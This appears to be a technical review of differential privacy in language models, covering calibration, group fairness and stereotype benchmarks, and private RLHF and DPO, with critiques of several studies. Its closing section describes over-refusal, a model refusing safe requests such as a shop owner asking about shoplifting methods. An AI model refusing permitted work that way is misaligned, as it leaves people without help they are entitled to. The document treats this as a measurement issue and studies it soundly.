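Private classifiers can be overconfident even though private language models make flatter predictions, because the studies measured different things. Ramesh and colleagues measured how widely GPT-J spread its predictions, not whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and a model with flatter predictions can still be overconfident. Suppose a private model gives its likeliest token a probability of 40% but is right only 25% of the time, while a non-private model gives 60% and is right 60% of the time. The private model is less confident but worse calibrated. The tasks also differ. A classifier trains on thousands of examples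 of each label, so clipping can push it toward extreme confidence, while a language model may train on the right name only a few times and never learn to favour it.

Neither line of work measures whether a private language model is overconfident about whole claims. Testing whether its token probabilities are calibrated wouldn't settle this, because the same claim can be worded in many ways. Kalai and Vempala note that very simple models can have well-calibrated token probabilities and still write gibberish.

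### Training a private model to admit uncertainty

Ramesh and colleagues didn't test whether further training could teach private models to say that they don't know. They expect it might reduce hallucination but not eliminate it. None of their models had been trained as an assistant, and all of them were continuing text in the style of an encyclopedia, where writers rarely admit ignorance. Their hallucination rates may therefore be a poor guide to a chatbot's.

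Such training may help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives lead to errors even when the data contains none, so a natural remedy is to change the objective. Kalai and Vempala observe that training after pretraining already reduces hallucination in ordinary models, though it makes them somewhat less calibrated. If private models mostly lack knowledge, they should ideally say when they don't know something, which doesn't require learning more private facts.

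To decline the right questions, a model needs a reliable sign of gaps in its knowledge. Flat predictions are not a reliable sign, because Ramesh and colleagues' private models also had flatter predictions on topics where their knowledge had not worsened. If a private model used a flatness threshold borrowed from a non-private one, it would decline too many questions it could answer.

*Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, 2023) reports a similar problem in classifiers that may decline to answer. DP made them worse at separating their correct answers from their errors, beyond the loss in accuracy. They could still match the accuracy of non-private models on the questions they answered, but they had to answer considerably fewer as the privacy budget tightened. Several popular methods for deciding when to decline also increased the risk of leakage. One method that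 worked well uses only the intermediate versions of the model saved during private training.

When a model writes reports about a private dataset, separate software can check its claims. *PrivCert* (Takahashi and Hiraoka, 2026) proposes a system that counts how many records support a statement, adds noise to the count, and releases the statement only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold by a safe margin. In the paper's experiments, ordinary private text generation often produced claims with little support in the data, but such claims were rare when the system checked them.

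They also prove how much support any such check needs. If it may approve an unsupported statement with probability at most β, it can't approve a supported one at least half the time until the number of supporting records exceeds the highest unsupported count by

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{2\beta},$$

rounded up. With ε = 1 and β = 5%, that is three records. If 100 statements share the same budget equally, each needs 231, so a long report requires a large dataset. The check confirms only that the records support a statement. If many patients' notes contain the same mistake, the mistake will pass.

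## Tests of social bias and group fairness

Private training could lower a model's accuracy more for some social groups than for others, or it could make the model's output more stereotyped. These effects need different tests, and a model can do worse on one while improving on the other. The studies below concern differential privacy. A separate problem with data minimization is that the software that masks names misses some groups' names more often than others'.

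### Why small groups can lose more accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, explained how DP-SGD can disadvantage a small group. Their clearest experiment used photographs of handwritten digits. They kept only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit, then trained a classifier with batches of 256, a clipping threshold of 1 and a noise multiplier of 0.8 (ε = 6.2). Their figures allow a rough calculation of what happens in one early update, if all the images of a digit pull the model in the same direction:

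1. An average batch contains about 28 images of a common digit, such as 2, but only two or three 8s.
2. The model makes larger errors on the digit it rarely sees, so the gradients for 8s are longer. Early in ordinary training, their average gradient had a length of about 12, compared with at most 3 for common digits. The 2s therefore pull with a total force of up to 84 and the 8s with about 28, a ratio of 3 to 1.
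3. Clipping shortens every gradient to a length of 1. The forces are now 28 and 2.3, a ratio of 12 to 1, so the 8s have lost the extra weight that their large errors gave them.
4. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. The 2s pull 35 times as hard as that, and the 8s only about three times as hard.

Without clipping or noise, the classifier recognized 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With clipping alone or noise alone, it recognized 93% of the 8s. With both, it recognized only 77% of the 8s, but 98% of the 2s. Longer training did not close the gap.

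Larger batches narrowed the gap but raised ε. This matters for large language models because VaultGemma's batches were big enough for a pattern in 1% of the sequences to stand out clearly from the noise. Clipping would still remove the extra weight of the group's errors, so some disadvantage could remain, but the drop from 93% to 77% required both clipping and noise.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested a language task, judging whether tweets were positive or negative. They trained on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, and DP lowered accuracy much more on the latter. But the private model had trouble learning the task, so they gave 90% of the tweets an emoji that revealed the answer, with different emojis for each dialect. The result may therefore show only that private models are slow to learn a rare symbol, rather than a dialect.

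Their model of Reddit posts shows that the effect doesn't always depend on minority status. The private model predicted the next word less accurately than a non-private one for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, but much more accurately for people with tiny vocabularies. It had learned to predict the most popular words, and people with tiny vocabularies used few others.

### Later tests on language tasks

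Later experiments mostly confirm that DP can widen accuracy gaps, but the gaps are often small. In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify blog posts by topic and product reviews by sentiment. They measured the gap between the best and worst F1 scores among groups of writers defined by age and gender. At ε ≈ 1, the gap rose from 0.108 to 0.136 on the blog posts and from 0.018 to 0.037 on British reviews.

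Hansen and colleagues then tried a training method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Under this method, DP narrowed the gap between groups in four of five datasets. They suggest that the method works only with strong regularization, which DP's noise provides. The clearest improvement was on photographs of faces, where the gap in accuracy fell from 0.514 to 0.056. The evidence from text is weaker. On blog posts, the gap was 0.078 without privacy and 0.077 at ε ≈ 1. On American reviews, the gap narrowed but the overall F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.34, so the groups became more equal mainly because the model performed poorly for all of them.

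The method also requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that DP-SGD's usual privacy accounting doesn't cover methods that give some examples extra weight, so developers would have to check that the stated ε still holds.

Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more detailed test in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* They fine-tuned the last layers of BERT to recognize toxic comments, with ε between 0.5 and 9, and measured the AUC, here the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. The table shows how far the AUC fell on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, when training went from no privacy to ε = 0.5. The last column compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't.

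| Group mentioned | Training comments | Fall in AUC within the group | Fall in AUC, harmless comments about the group against other toxic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 7,589 | 0.079 | 0.067 |
| Male | 6,562 | 0.097 | 0.064 |
| White | 5,119 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| Black | 3,270 | 0.081 | 0.098 |
| Asian | 640 | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| Transgender | 445 | 0.008 | 0.082 |

Islam and colleagues count any fall in these scores as increased bias. But the AUC for all comments also fell, by 0.074, so most of these falls mainly show that the private model was worse overall. Within groups, scores fell least for the two smallest, the opposite of what the digit experiment would suggest. This may be chance, because the test set contained only 21 toxic comments about Asian people and 26 about transgender people. The clearest sign of unequal harm is the 0.098 fall in the score for harmless comments about Black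 people, which means the private model was more likely to rank them above toxic comments. A moderation system that used this model could wrongly remove more of those harmless comments.

Equalized odds, another common fairness measure, improved for most groups as privacy became stricter. It compares error rates between groups, so a detector that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. The private models missed more toxic comments about every group, and on a second dataset the share of toxic comments they caught fell from 62% to 37%.

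Poorly chosen training settings may cause part of these gaps, because researchers often reuse settings that suit non-private training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether tuning the settings directly on the private model removes the disparity, and found that it did so only sometimes. On one employment dataset, tuning improved accuracy but none of the fairness measures.

### Stereotypes after private fine-tuning

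Accuracy gaps don't show whether a model writes stereotyped text. Researchers often test for this with pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, one stereotyped and the other not. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% is neutral.

Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned DistilGPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. They report that DP increased bias on all six of their gender measures, and on a test of racial and religious stereotypes. These are two of their results:

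| Model | Stereotype score, race and religion | Toxicity after male prompts | Toxicity after female prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.2 | 0.074 | 0.092 |
| Fine-tuned, no privacy | 57.3 | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 3 | 60.1 | 0.068 | 0.120 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 10 | 58.4 | 0.052 | 0.131 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 20 | 58.2 | 0.081 | 0.167 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia made the model less stereotyped. Private fine-tuning achieved about two-thirds of that improvement at ε = 20 and almost none at ε = 3. On this test, DP preserved some or nearly all of an existing bias but did not add to it.

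The toxicity results are harder to explain this way, because the gap between male and female prompts rose well above its starting level. The gap was also largest at ε = 20, where the noise was weakest, so noise alone is an unlikely cause. Clipping, which used the same low threshold in every private run, is a more likely one. Whether the gap grew also depends on how it is measured. At ε = 3, the difference in toxicity was three times as large as without privacy, but the ratio of female to male toxicity was slightly lower (1.8, compared with 1.9 without privacy).

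Srivastava and colleagues attribute the extra bias to gradient clipping, which they argue removes more of what the model could learn from less common, non-stereotyped sentences. Text with many female words produced larger gradients than text with many male words, and private training widened the difference.

The remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, makes such sentences more common by copying each training sentence and swapping its gendered words, so that "the man works as a doctor" also appears as "the woman works as a doctor". This reduced bias on every measure, and it also reduced the extra bias that came with DP. In one experiment at ε = 50, the toxicity gap was 0.098 without augmentation and 0.065 with it, compared with 0.027 for a model trained without privacy or augmentation. Augmentation therefore removed about half of the increase that came with DP. It worked less well for sentiment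 than for counts of male and female words.

If the privacy accounting treats a sentence and its twin as separate records, the bound for the person who wrote the original doubles to 2ε (ignoring δ), which is a weaker guarantee. This may be harmless in practice. *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (2023) reports that GPT-2 models trained with both DP and augmentation resisted membership inference better than models trained with DP alone. The same study found no negative effect of DP on fairness across six set-ups, so the amplification that Srivastava and colleagues observed does not always occur, even in closely related models.

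### VaultGemma's stereotype scores

Private pretraining appears to have the opposite effect. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B on four kinds of task. VaultGemma was usually less stereotyped when they compared the probabilities of paired sentences:

| Test | Items | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
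|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (nine kinds of stereotype) | 1,508 | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias type 1 (gender and occupation) | 396 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias type 2 (gender and occupation) | 396 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| StereoSet, choice of a word | 2,106 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, choice of the next sentence | 2,123 | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |

The differences between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 on CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias type 1 are probably too large to be due to chance. On StereoSet the models differ by about two points, which could be sampling error.

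Tenorio and colleagues suggest that DP weakens memorized links between social groups and stereotypical traits. In WinoBias's type 1 sentences, a reader has to use the meaning to work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The mechanic called the nurse because he needed medical advice." In type 2 sentences, the grammar is enough, as in "The mechanic called the nurse and thanked her." The researchers conclude that DP affects stereotypes but not grammar, because VaultGemma was neutral on type 1 but resembled the other models on type 2.

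VaultGemma's neutral score on type 1 may mean only that it couldn't tell who needed the advice. Grammar shows that the pronoun in the second sentence refers to the nurse, but not whether the nurse is a man or a woman. VaultGemma preferred the stereotypical pronoun 61.6% of the time on type 2, so it had clearly learned which occupations people associate with each gender.

### Differences in generated text

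Lower stereotype scores didn't consistently lead to fairer writing. Tenorio and colleagues had the models complete prompts from two collections, BOLD and HolisticBias, and used software to classify the completions. "Regard" is whether a text presents a group positively, neutrally or negatively. The figures are average gaps in percentage points between men and women, or between White and Black people, and smaller gaps are better.

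| Prompts | Measure | Groups | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | Regard | gender | 0.75 | 5.36 | 3.98 |
| BOLD | Regard | race | 1.01 | 1.80 | 2.34 |
| BOLD | Sentiment | gender | 2.60 | 6.46 | 2.25 |
| BOLD | Sentiment | race | 3.09 | 2.80 | 3.81 |
| HolisticBias | Regard | gender | 2.35 | 0.90 | 1.96 |
| HolisticBias | Regard | race | 3.37 | 4.28 | 4.95 |
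| HolisticBias | Sentiment | gender | 2.15 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| HolisticBias | Sentiment | race | 1.73 | 1.68 | 2.12 |

VaultGemma had the smallest gap in three of the eight rows, all of them for regard, and the largest in two. It did better on toxicity. With HolisticBias prompts about Black people, 3.0% of its completions were toxic, compared with 5.3% for Gemma 3 and 5.6% for Gemma 2. For prompts about White people, the rates were 2.2%, 3.2% and 3.6% respectively, so VaultGemma also had the smallest racial gap. On BOLD, all three models produced toxic text less than 0.5% of the time, too rarely to compare them.

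Probability tests and writing tests can disagree because they examine different parts of a model's predictions. A stereotype score records which of two fixed sentences is more likely, even if the model would almost never write either. The score also doesn't reflect the size of the preference, so a pair with probabilities of 0.0011 for the stereotyped sentence and 0.0010 for its counterpart counts as much as a pair with 0.0100 and 0.0010. A small shift in probability can reverse many close pairs and hardly change what the model writes. Written text also depends on the sampling method and the wording of the prompt.

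### When equal scores mean random answers

VaultGemma looks almost perfectly fair on BBQ, a question-answering test, but so would a model that answered at random. BBQ asks questions such as which of two people is bad with technology, and offers a stereotyped answer, the opposite answer and "can't be determined". When the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, the stereotype score is the percentage of stereotyped answers among the stereotyped and opposite answers chosen. VaultGemma scored between 49 and 51.5 in four categories.

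When the text contained the answer, VaultGemma chose correctly 31% to 36% of the time, about what guessing would give (33%). A model that picks letters at random chooses stereotyped and opposite answers equally often, so it scores close to 50 whatever associations it has learned. Gemma 2 2B got 45% to 50% of these questions right, so its scores near 50 are slightly more informative.

The tests on tables of personal data have the same problem. In one, the models read a description of a person from US census data and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000. Without worked examples in the prompt, Gemma 3 and Gemma 2 were right exactly 50% of the time and showed no racial gap, but a model that gives everyone the same answer would also show no gap. With four balanced examples, Gemma 3 reached 66% accuracy and its largest gap in error rates between Black and White people was 12 percentage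 points, while VaultGemma reached 54% with a gap of 5 points. VaultGemma's smaller gap is hard to attribute to private training because its accuracy was barely above chance. All three models also stayed close to chance when predicting reoffending and credit risk.

### Less bias or a weaker model?

VaultGemma's lower stereotype scores may reflect its weaker grasp of language. Stereotypes are regularities in text, so a model that learns fewer regularities will learn fewer stereotypes. The scores in the table fit this explanation. Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, showed the most stereotyping on every test, although the differences on WinoBias type 2 were negligible.

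The theory of DP-SGD also gives little reason to expect a special effect on stereotypes. DP mainly hides patterns that appear in only a few records, and a common stereotype appears in thousands. Tenorio and colleagues propose that clipping and noise stop the model from memorizing frequent pairings of groups and traits, but DP would more plausibly stop it from learning the rare sentences that contradict a stereotype, as Srivastava and colleagues argue.

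A better-controlled experiment, with a different kind of privacy, supports the weaker-model explanation. Arnold, Gröbner and Schreiner (2024), in *Characterizing Stereotypical Bias from Privacy-preserving Pre-Training*, pretrained copies of BERT that differed only in how heavily software had altered their training text. The software adds noise to each word's position in a map of meanings and substitutes the nearest word, so "Haiti" might become "Cuba". Pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity for models that fill in blanks, measures how poorly each model had learned ordinary language:

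| Alteration of the text | Pseudo-perplexity | StereoSet, choice of a word | StereoSet, choice of the next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Moderate | 503 | 57.1 | 55.0 |
| Heavy | 2,056 | 53.8 | 52.3 |

As the models became worse at language, their average scores moved toward 50. The results on CrowS-Pairs were less uniform. The score for sexual orientation fell from 67.9 to 51.2, while the score for race rose from 52.3 to 56.4. Arnold and colleagues consider most of the changes on that test negligible, but not the one for sexual orientation. Weaker language ability alone may therefore not explain the changes in every category, and substituting words could introduce its own biases.

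However, VaultGemma could understand the sentences in StereoSet's word test. It preferred a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one 97.0% of the time, almost as often as Gemma 3 (97.2%). But rejecting nonsense is easy, and VaultGemma's much lower scores on harder benchmarks show that a model can do it and still have learned far less.

Three experiments could separate the explanations:

- **A weaker non-private model.** Gemma 3 270M performs about as well as VaultGemma on several capability benchmarks. If it also scores about 58 on CrowS-Pairs, there is little left for privacy to explain.
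- **A matched baseline at equal loss.** Researchers could train the baseline that VaultGemma lacks and test it at the point where its loss equals VaultGemma's. Any remaining difference in stereotyping would come from how private training works and not from how much the model has learned.
- **Harmless associations.** The same kind of test could use pairings such as fishermen and boats, matched to the stereotypes for frequency. If VaultGemma's preference for these is weaker by the same amount, DP has no particular effect on stereotypes.

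### Why pretraining and fine-tuning can differ in sign

In Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, private fine-tuning seemed to increase stereotyping, while private pretraining seemed to reduce it. Both results could arise because private training moves a model less far from its starting point. Pretraining starts from an untrained model, which has no associations and should score about 50, while fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned the web's stereotypes.

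| Experiment | Starting point | After non-private training | After private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues, fine-tuning, StereoSet | 60.2 | 57.3 | 60.1 |
| Arnold and colleagues, pretraining, StereoSet word choice | about 50 | 60.5 | 53.8 |
| Tenorio and colleagues, pretraining, CrowS-Pairs | about 50 | 63.0 (Gemma 3 1B) | 58.0 |

In every row, the private score lies between the starting point and the non-private score, as would happen if private fine-tuning moved the model less far from its starting point. If this explanation is right, a model fine-tuned on text more stereotyped than its pretraining data should come out less biased with private training than without it, but these experiments didn't test that. The explanation doesn't account for the toxicity gap in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, which grew beyond both the starting point and the non-private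 result. Private fine-tuning can therefore probably also add bias of its own.

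## Preference training and refusal under privacy constraints

Preference training shapes much of a chatbot's behaviour and teaches many models to refuse harmful requests. It uses people's comparisons of responses, which can be sensitive, so several teams have trained models on these comparisons with differential privacy (DP) and measured how well the models learned. No published study appears to have tested whether such models still refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the evidence on refusal is indirect.

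### How a model learns from comparisons

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Finally, they use a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

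Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves. For a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

$$L=-\ln s\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β, often 0.1, sets how strongly the loss discourages drift from that copy. The expression in the large brackets is the reward margin, which measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The margin is zero before training, so the loss starts at ln 2, about 0.693. Reward accuracy is the share of unseen pairs with a positive margin, so guessing gives 50%.

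Preference ratings can reveal confidential information. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician whose rating of a diagnostic answer draws on a patient's health information, and a lawyer whose rating reflects privileged discussions.

Models memorize the preference choices they are trained on. Jiang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows a prompt and both responses and guesses which response the person chose. Ordinary DPO raised the attacker's success on training pairs by 7 to 10 percentage points more than on unseen pairs. With their private version of DPO at ε = 0.5, the difference was below one point.

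### Private RLHF

Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) were the first to study reinforcement learning alignment under DP, in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They used DP-SGD in all three stages of RLHF and trained each stage on separate data. If nobody contributes data to more than one stage, the privacy budget for the whole process equals the budget for a single stage. If someone contributed to all three, their privacy losses would add up.

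The reward model needs protection even though developers don't release it, because every update in the last stage depends on its scores. A non-private reward model would carry information about all its training data into each update and invalidate the usual privacy accounting. Wu and colleagues also simplified PPO by going over each batch once instead of the normal several times, using larger batches, and training only LoRA adapters.

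In their main test, GPT-2 models learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The table gives the average reward:

| Model | Before training | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.30 | 1.47 | 2.74 | 2.81 | 3.10 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 2.39 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.45 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.24 | 0.71 | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.32 |

In their summary, Wu and colleagues compare GPT-2 Large's reward of 3.20 at ε = 4 with GPT-2 Medium's 3.45, the best non-private reward. GPT-2 Large's reward was only 0.12 below that of its own non-private version, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the private reward (±0.23). But at ε = 1 it had the lowest reward of the three models, so the claim that larger models do better under privacy holds only for the looser privacy budgets.

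The reward in this test came from an existing classifier that judges whether a text is positive, not from human preferences. A cheerful tone is the sort of broad pattern that private training should learn easily. Wu and colleagues also tested a summarization task that uses human preferences, and they describe their overall results as competitive with non-private training.

### Doubts about a strong result

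Much stronger results come from Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*. They replaced DP-SGD with a private version of AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. A public reward model scored each trained model's answers to 300 prompts. With DPO, the scores were:

| Model | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | No privacy |
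|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 1.598 | 1.493 | 1.702 | 1.881 | 1.873 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.438 | 1.369 | 1.527 | 1.648 | 1.641 |
| GPT-2 | 1.153 | 1.097 | 1.284 | 1.424 | 1.451 |

The method as described could not have produced these scores, which would mean that privacy does not reduce performance at ε = 3. The method clips the average gradient of a batch, whereas DP-SGD clips each example's gradient, and it adds the noise after averaging, so a larger batch does not reduce the noise. By Chen and colleagues' formula, ε = 3 over three passes requires a noise multiplier σ of about 7. If training updated all eight billion parameters of the Llama model, the noise vector would be about 640,000 times as long as the clipped gradient. The experiments probably used a different procedure. The paper also gives two contradictory accounts of how ε was calculated.

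The DeepSeek figures are also too regular. For two of the three optimizers, PPO scores exactly 0.0250 below DPO at all eight privacy budgets. It is hard to see how separate training runs, each scored on sampled text, could differ by the same amount to four decimal places. This study therefore deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

### Hiding only the choice

Protecting a whole comparison may be unnecessary. In many preference datasets, the prompts come from public sources and a language model wrote the responses, so the only private part is which response the person chose. Jiang and colleagues define preference privacy, which requires that swapping the preferred and rejected responses in one example change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, with no additive δ term. An attacker who starts with even odds about someone's choice can become at most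 73% sure at ε = 1 and 62% at ε = 0.5.

The simplest way to meet this guarantee is randomized response, a technique developed in 1965 for sensitive survey questions. The developer keeps each label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and flips it otherwise. At ε = 1, about 27% of the labels are flipped. Ordinary DPO treats every flipped label as genuine, so it learns weaker preferences than people have.

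Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, corrects for this by using the structure of the DPO gradient. For one example, the gradient is

$$-\beta\,\psi\,v,\qquad v=\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

The vector v points toward making the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The number ψ, which equals s(−margin), is ½ at the start of training and falls toward zero as the model comes to favour the preferred response.

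If the person had made the opposite choice, the gradient would lie on the same line, with ψ − 1 in place of ψ. Every other part of the gradient depends only on the text, which the attacker already knows. To hide the choice, PrivDPO therefore only has to randomize one number per example. It replaces ψ with

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},\\[2ex] \psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

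This random number averages exactly ψ, so the updates are correct on average. The next table shows the pull toward the preferred response at ε = 1 for two values of ψ. At ψ = 0.5 the model does not yet favour either response, and at ψ = 0.2 it already favours the preferred one by 80 to 20.

| Method | ψ | Pull in 73% of cases | Pull in 27% of cases | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
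| Randomized response | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.23 |
| PrivDPO | 0.5 | 1.08 | −1.08 | 0.50 |
| No privacy | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Randomized response | 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.80 | −0.07 |
| PrivDPO | 0.2 | 0.78 | −1.38 | 0.20 |

With randomized response, the average training update falls to zero once the model favours the right response by 73 to 27, and beyond that point training weakens the preference. PrivDPO's updates continue to strengthen that preference on average, but individually they are larger and noisier. Averaging over a batch reduces that noise.

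The formula also shows that PrivDPO is close to randomized response. If a developer flipped 27% of the labels, ran DPO on the result, and added 1/(e^ε − 1), or 0.58, to ψ in every example, the updates would have the same distribution as PrivDPO's. This version would have an advantage in longer training, because the developer could reuse the flipped labels without further privacy loss. PrivDPO draws new random numbers on every pass, so two passes double ε.

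PrivDPO multiplies each example's loss by a random weight, ψ̃/ψ, before calculating the gradient. It doesn't need a separate gradient for each example, and it trains almost as fast as ordinary DPO.

Developers usually prepare a model for DPO by fine-tuning it on the preferred responses, but this would reveal the preference labels. Jiang and colleagues protect the labels by fine-tuning on both responses equally. In a harmlessness dataset, however, the rejected response may be harmful. When it is, the model is trained on harmful answers as much as safe ones, and the private DPO stage has to undo the effect.

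### How much preference learning survives

Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which has 161,000 pairs of responses in conversations. The table gives reward accuracy on unseen pairs:

| Model | Randomized response, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Randomized response, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
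| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

At ε = 1, Qwen's accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Jiang and colleagues ran each setting only once, and accuracy varied by about one point between random seeds in preliminary tests, so a loss this small could be due to chance. The reward margin fell more clearly, from 0.393 to 0.316 for Qwen and from 0.309 to 0.156 for Pythia.

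Pythia may have lost more because it had more to learn. The Qwen and Llama models had already been instruction-tuned, and Jiang and colleagues can't rule out that this tuning included public preference data like their own. Such overlap would make the loss from privacy look smaller than it is, as in tests of private fine-tuning.

When GPT-4.1 judged the models' written answers at ε = 0.5, PrivDPO's answers beat ordinary DPO's in 40% to 49% of cases on the helpful-and-harmless prompts, where 50% would be a tie. On UltraFeedback, a dataset about following instructions and telling the truth, the figure was 49% to 50% for all three models. At the same privacy budget, larger Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached reward accuracies of 65.6% and 65.2% with PrivDPO, compared with 59.1% and 55.5% with randomized response.

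PrivDPO's advantage over randomized response must develop after the start of training, as the model becomes confident about some pairs. At the start, ψ is ½ for every pair, so the two methods produce updates that differ only in size, and AdamW, which Jiang and colleagues used throughout, largely cancels differences in size.

### Why DP-SGD learned almost nothing

Jiang and colleagues also ran DPO with DP-SGD, which protects the prompt and both responses as well as the choice between them. On Qwen2.5 3B at ε = 16, a weak guarantee, reward accuracy reached 55%, compared with 64% without privacy. The loss fell from 0.693 to 0.688, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 0.62. They conclude that DP-SGD is unsuitable for aligning large models with current techniques.

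Their training settings could explain much of this failure. They used batches of 64 for every method. With σ = 0.37 and three billion parameters, the noise in each update was about 320 times the clipping threshold, which is the maximum length of the average clipped gradient. The noise-batch ratio was nearly 5,000 times VaultGemma's. They varied only the clipping threshold, which scales the noise along with the gradients and so could not have solved the problem.

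A larger batch would not have weakened the privacy guarantee. Each example entered training only once, so σ could have stayed at 0.37 whatever the batch size. With batches of 4,096, the noise would have been about five times the threshold. A single pass would then have included only about 40 updates, so it would have needed a much higher learning rate than the 5 × 10⁻⁷ taken from ordinary DPO. Training LoRA adapters, as Wu and colleagues did, would have reduced the noise further.

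Jiang and colleagues also cite memory as a barrier, because their software could not split a model across chips while clipping each example's gradient. This limit is specific to their software, since Google trained VaultGemma with DP-SGD across many chips.

DPO itself may be part of the problem. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar point out that its gradient is the difference between the gradients for the two responses, and argue that this leaves a weaker signal than ordinary fine-tuning. They conjecture that the number of preference pairs needed grows with the number of adapter parameters and with 1/ε². They don't prove this, and their experiment used a model with 16 million parameters and 120 preference pairs. Running DP-SGD with large batches and a well-chosen learning rate would show which explanation matters more.

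### Equal ε, different protection

DP-SGD hides whether a whole example was in the data, but PrivDPO does not protect the prompts in the preference data at any value of ε, even if a prompt is a patient's question to a medical chatbot. These results therefore do not show that PrivDPO at ε = 1 is both more private and more accurate than DP-SGD at ε = 16. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that researchers who want to protect the full example typically use methods that add noise to gradients, such as DP-SGD.

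PrivDPO protects even the annotators' choices only one label at a time. Suppose an annotator picks the answer that favours the same political party on 100 prompts. At ε = 1, about 73 of the 100 randomized labels would still match those choices, so an attacker who could recover the labels from the updates could infer the annotator's politics with little doubt. Jiang and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

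### Two ways to get refusal wrong

Reward accuracy measures how often a model favours the preferred response in a pair of finished responses, averaged over pairs about helpfulness and pairs about harm. A model with high reward accuracy may still refuse poorly, because it could favour a refusal over a harmful answer when comparing the two but write the harmful answer when given only the prompt.

Refusal calibration needs two tests, one for how often the model complies with harmful requests and one for how often it over-refuses. The benchmark *OR-Bench* (2024) defines over-refusal as refusing to help even though a safe and plausible answer is possible. One of its examples is a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods.

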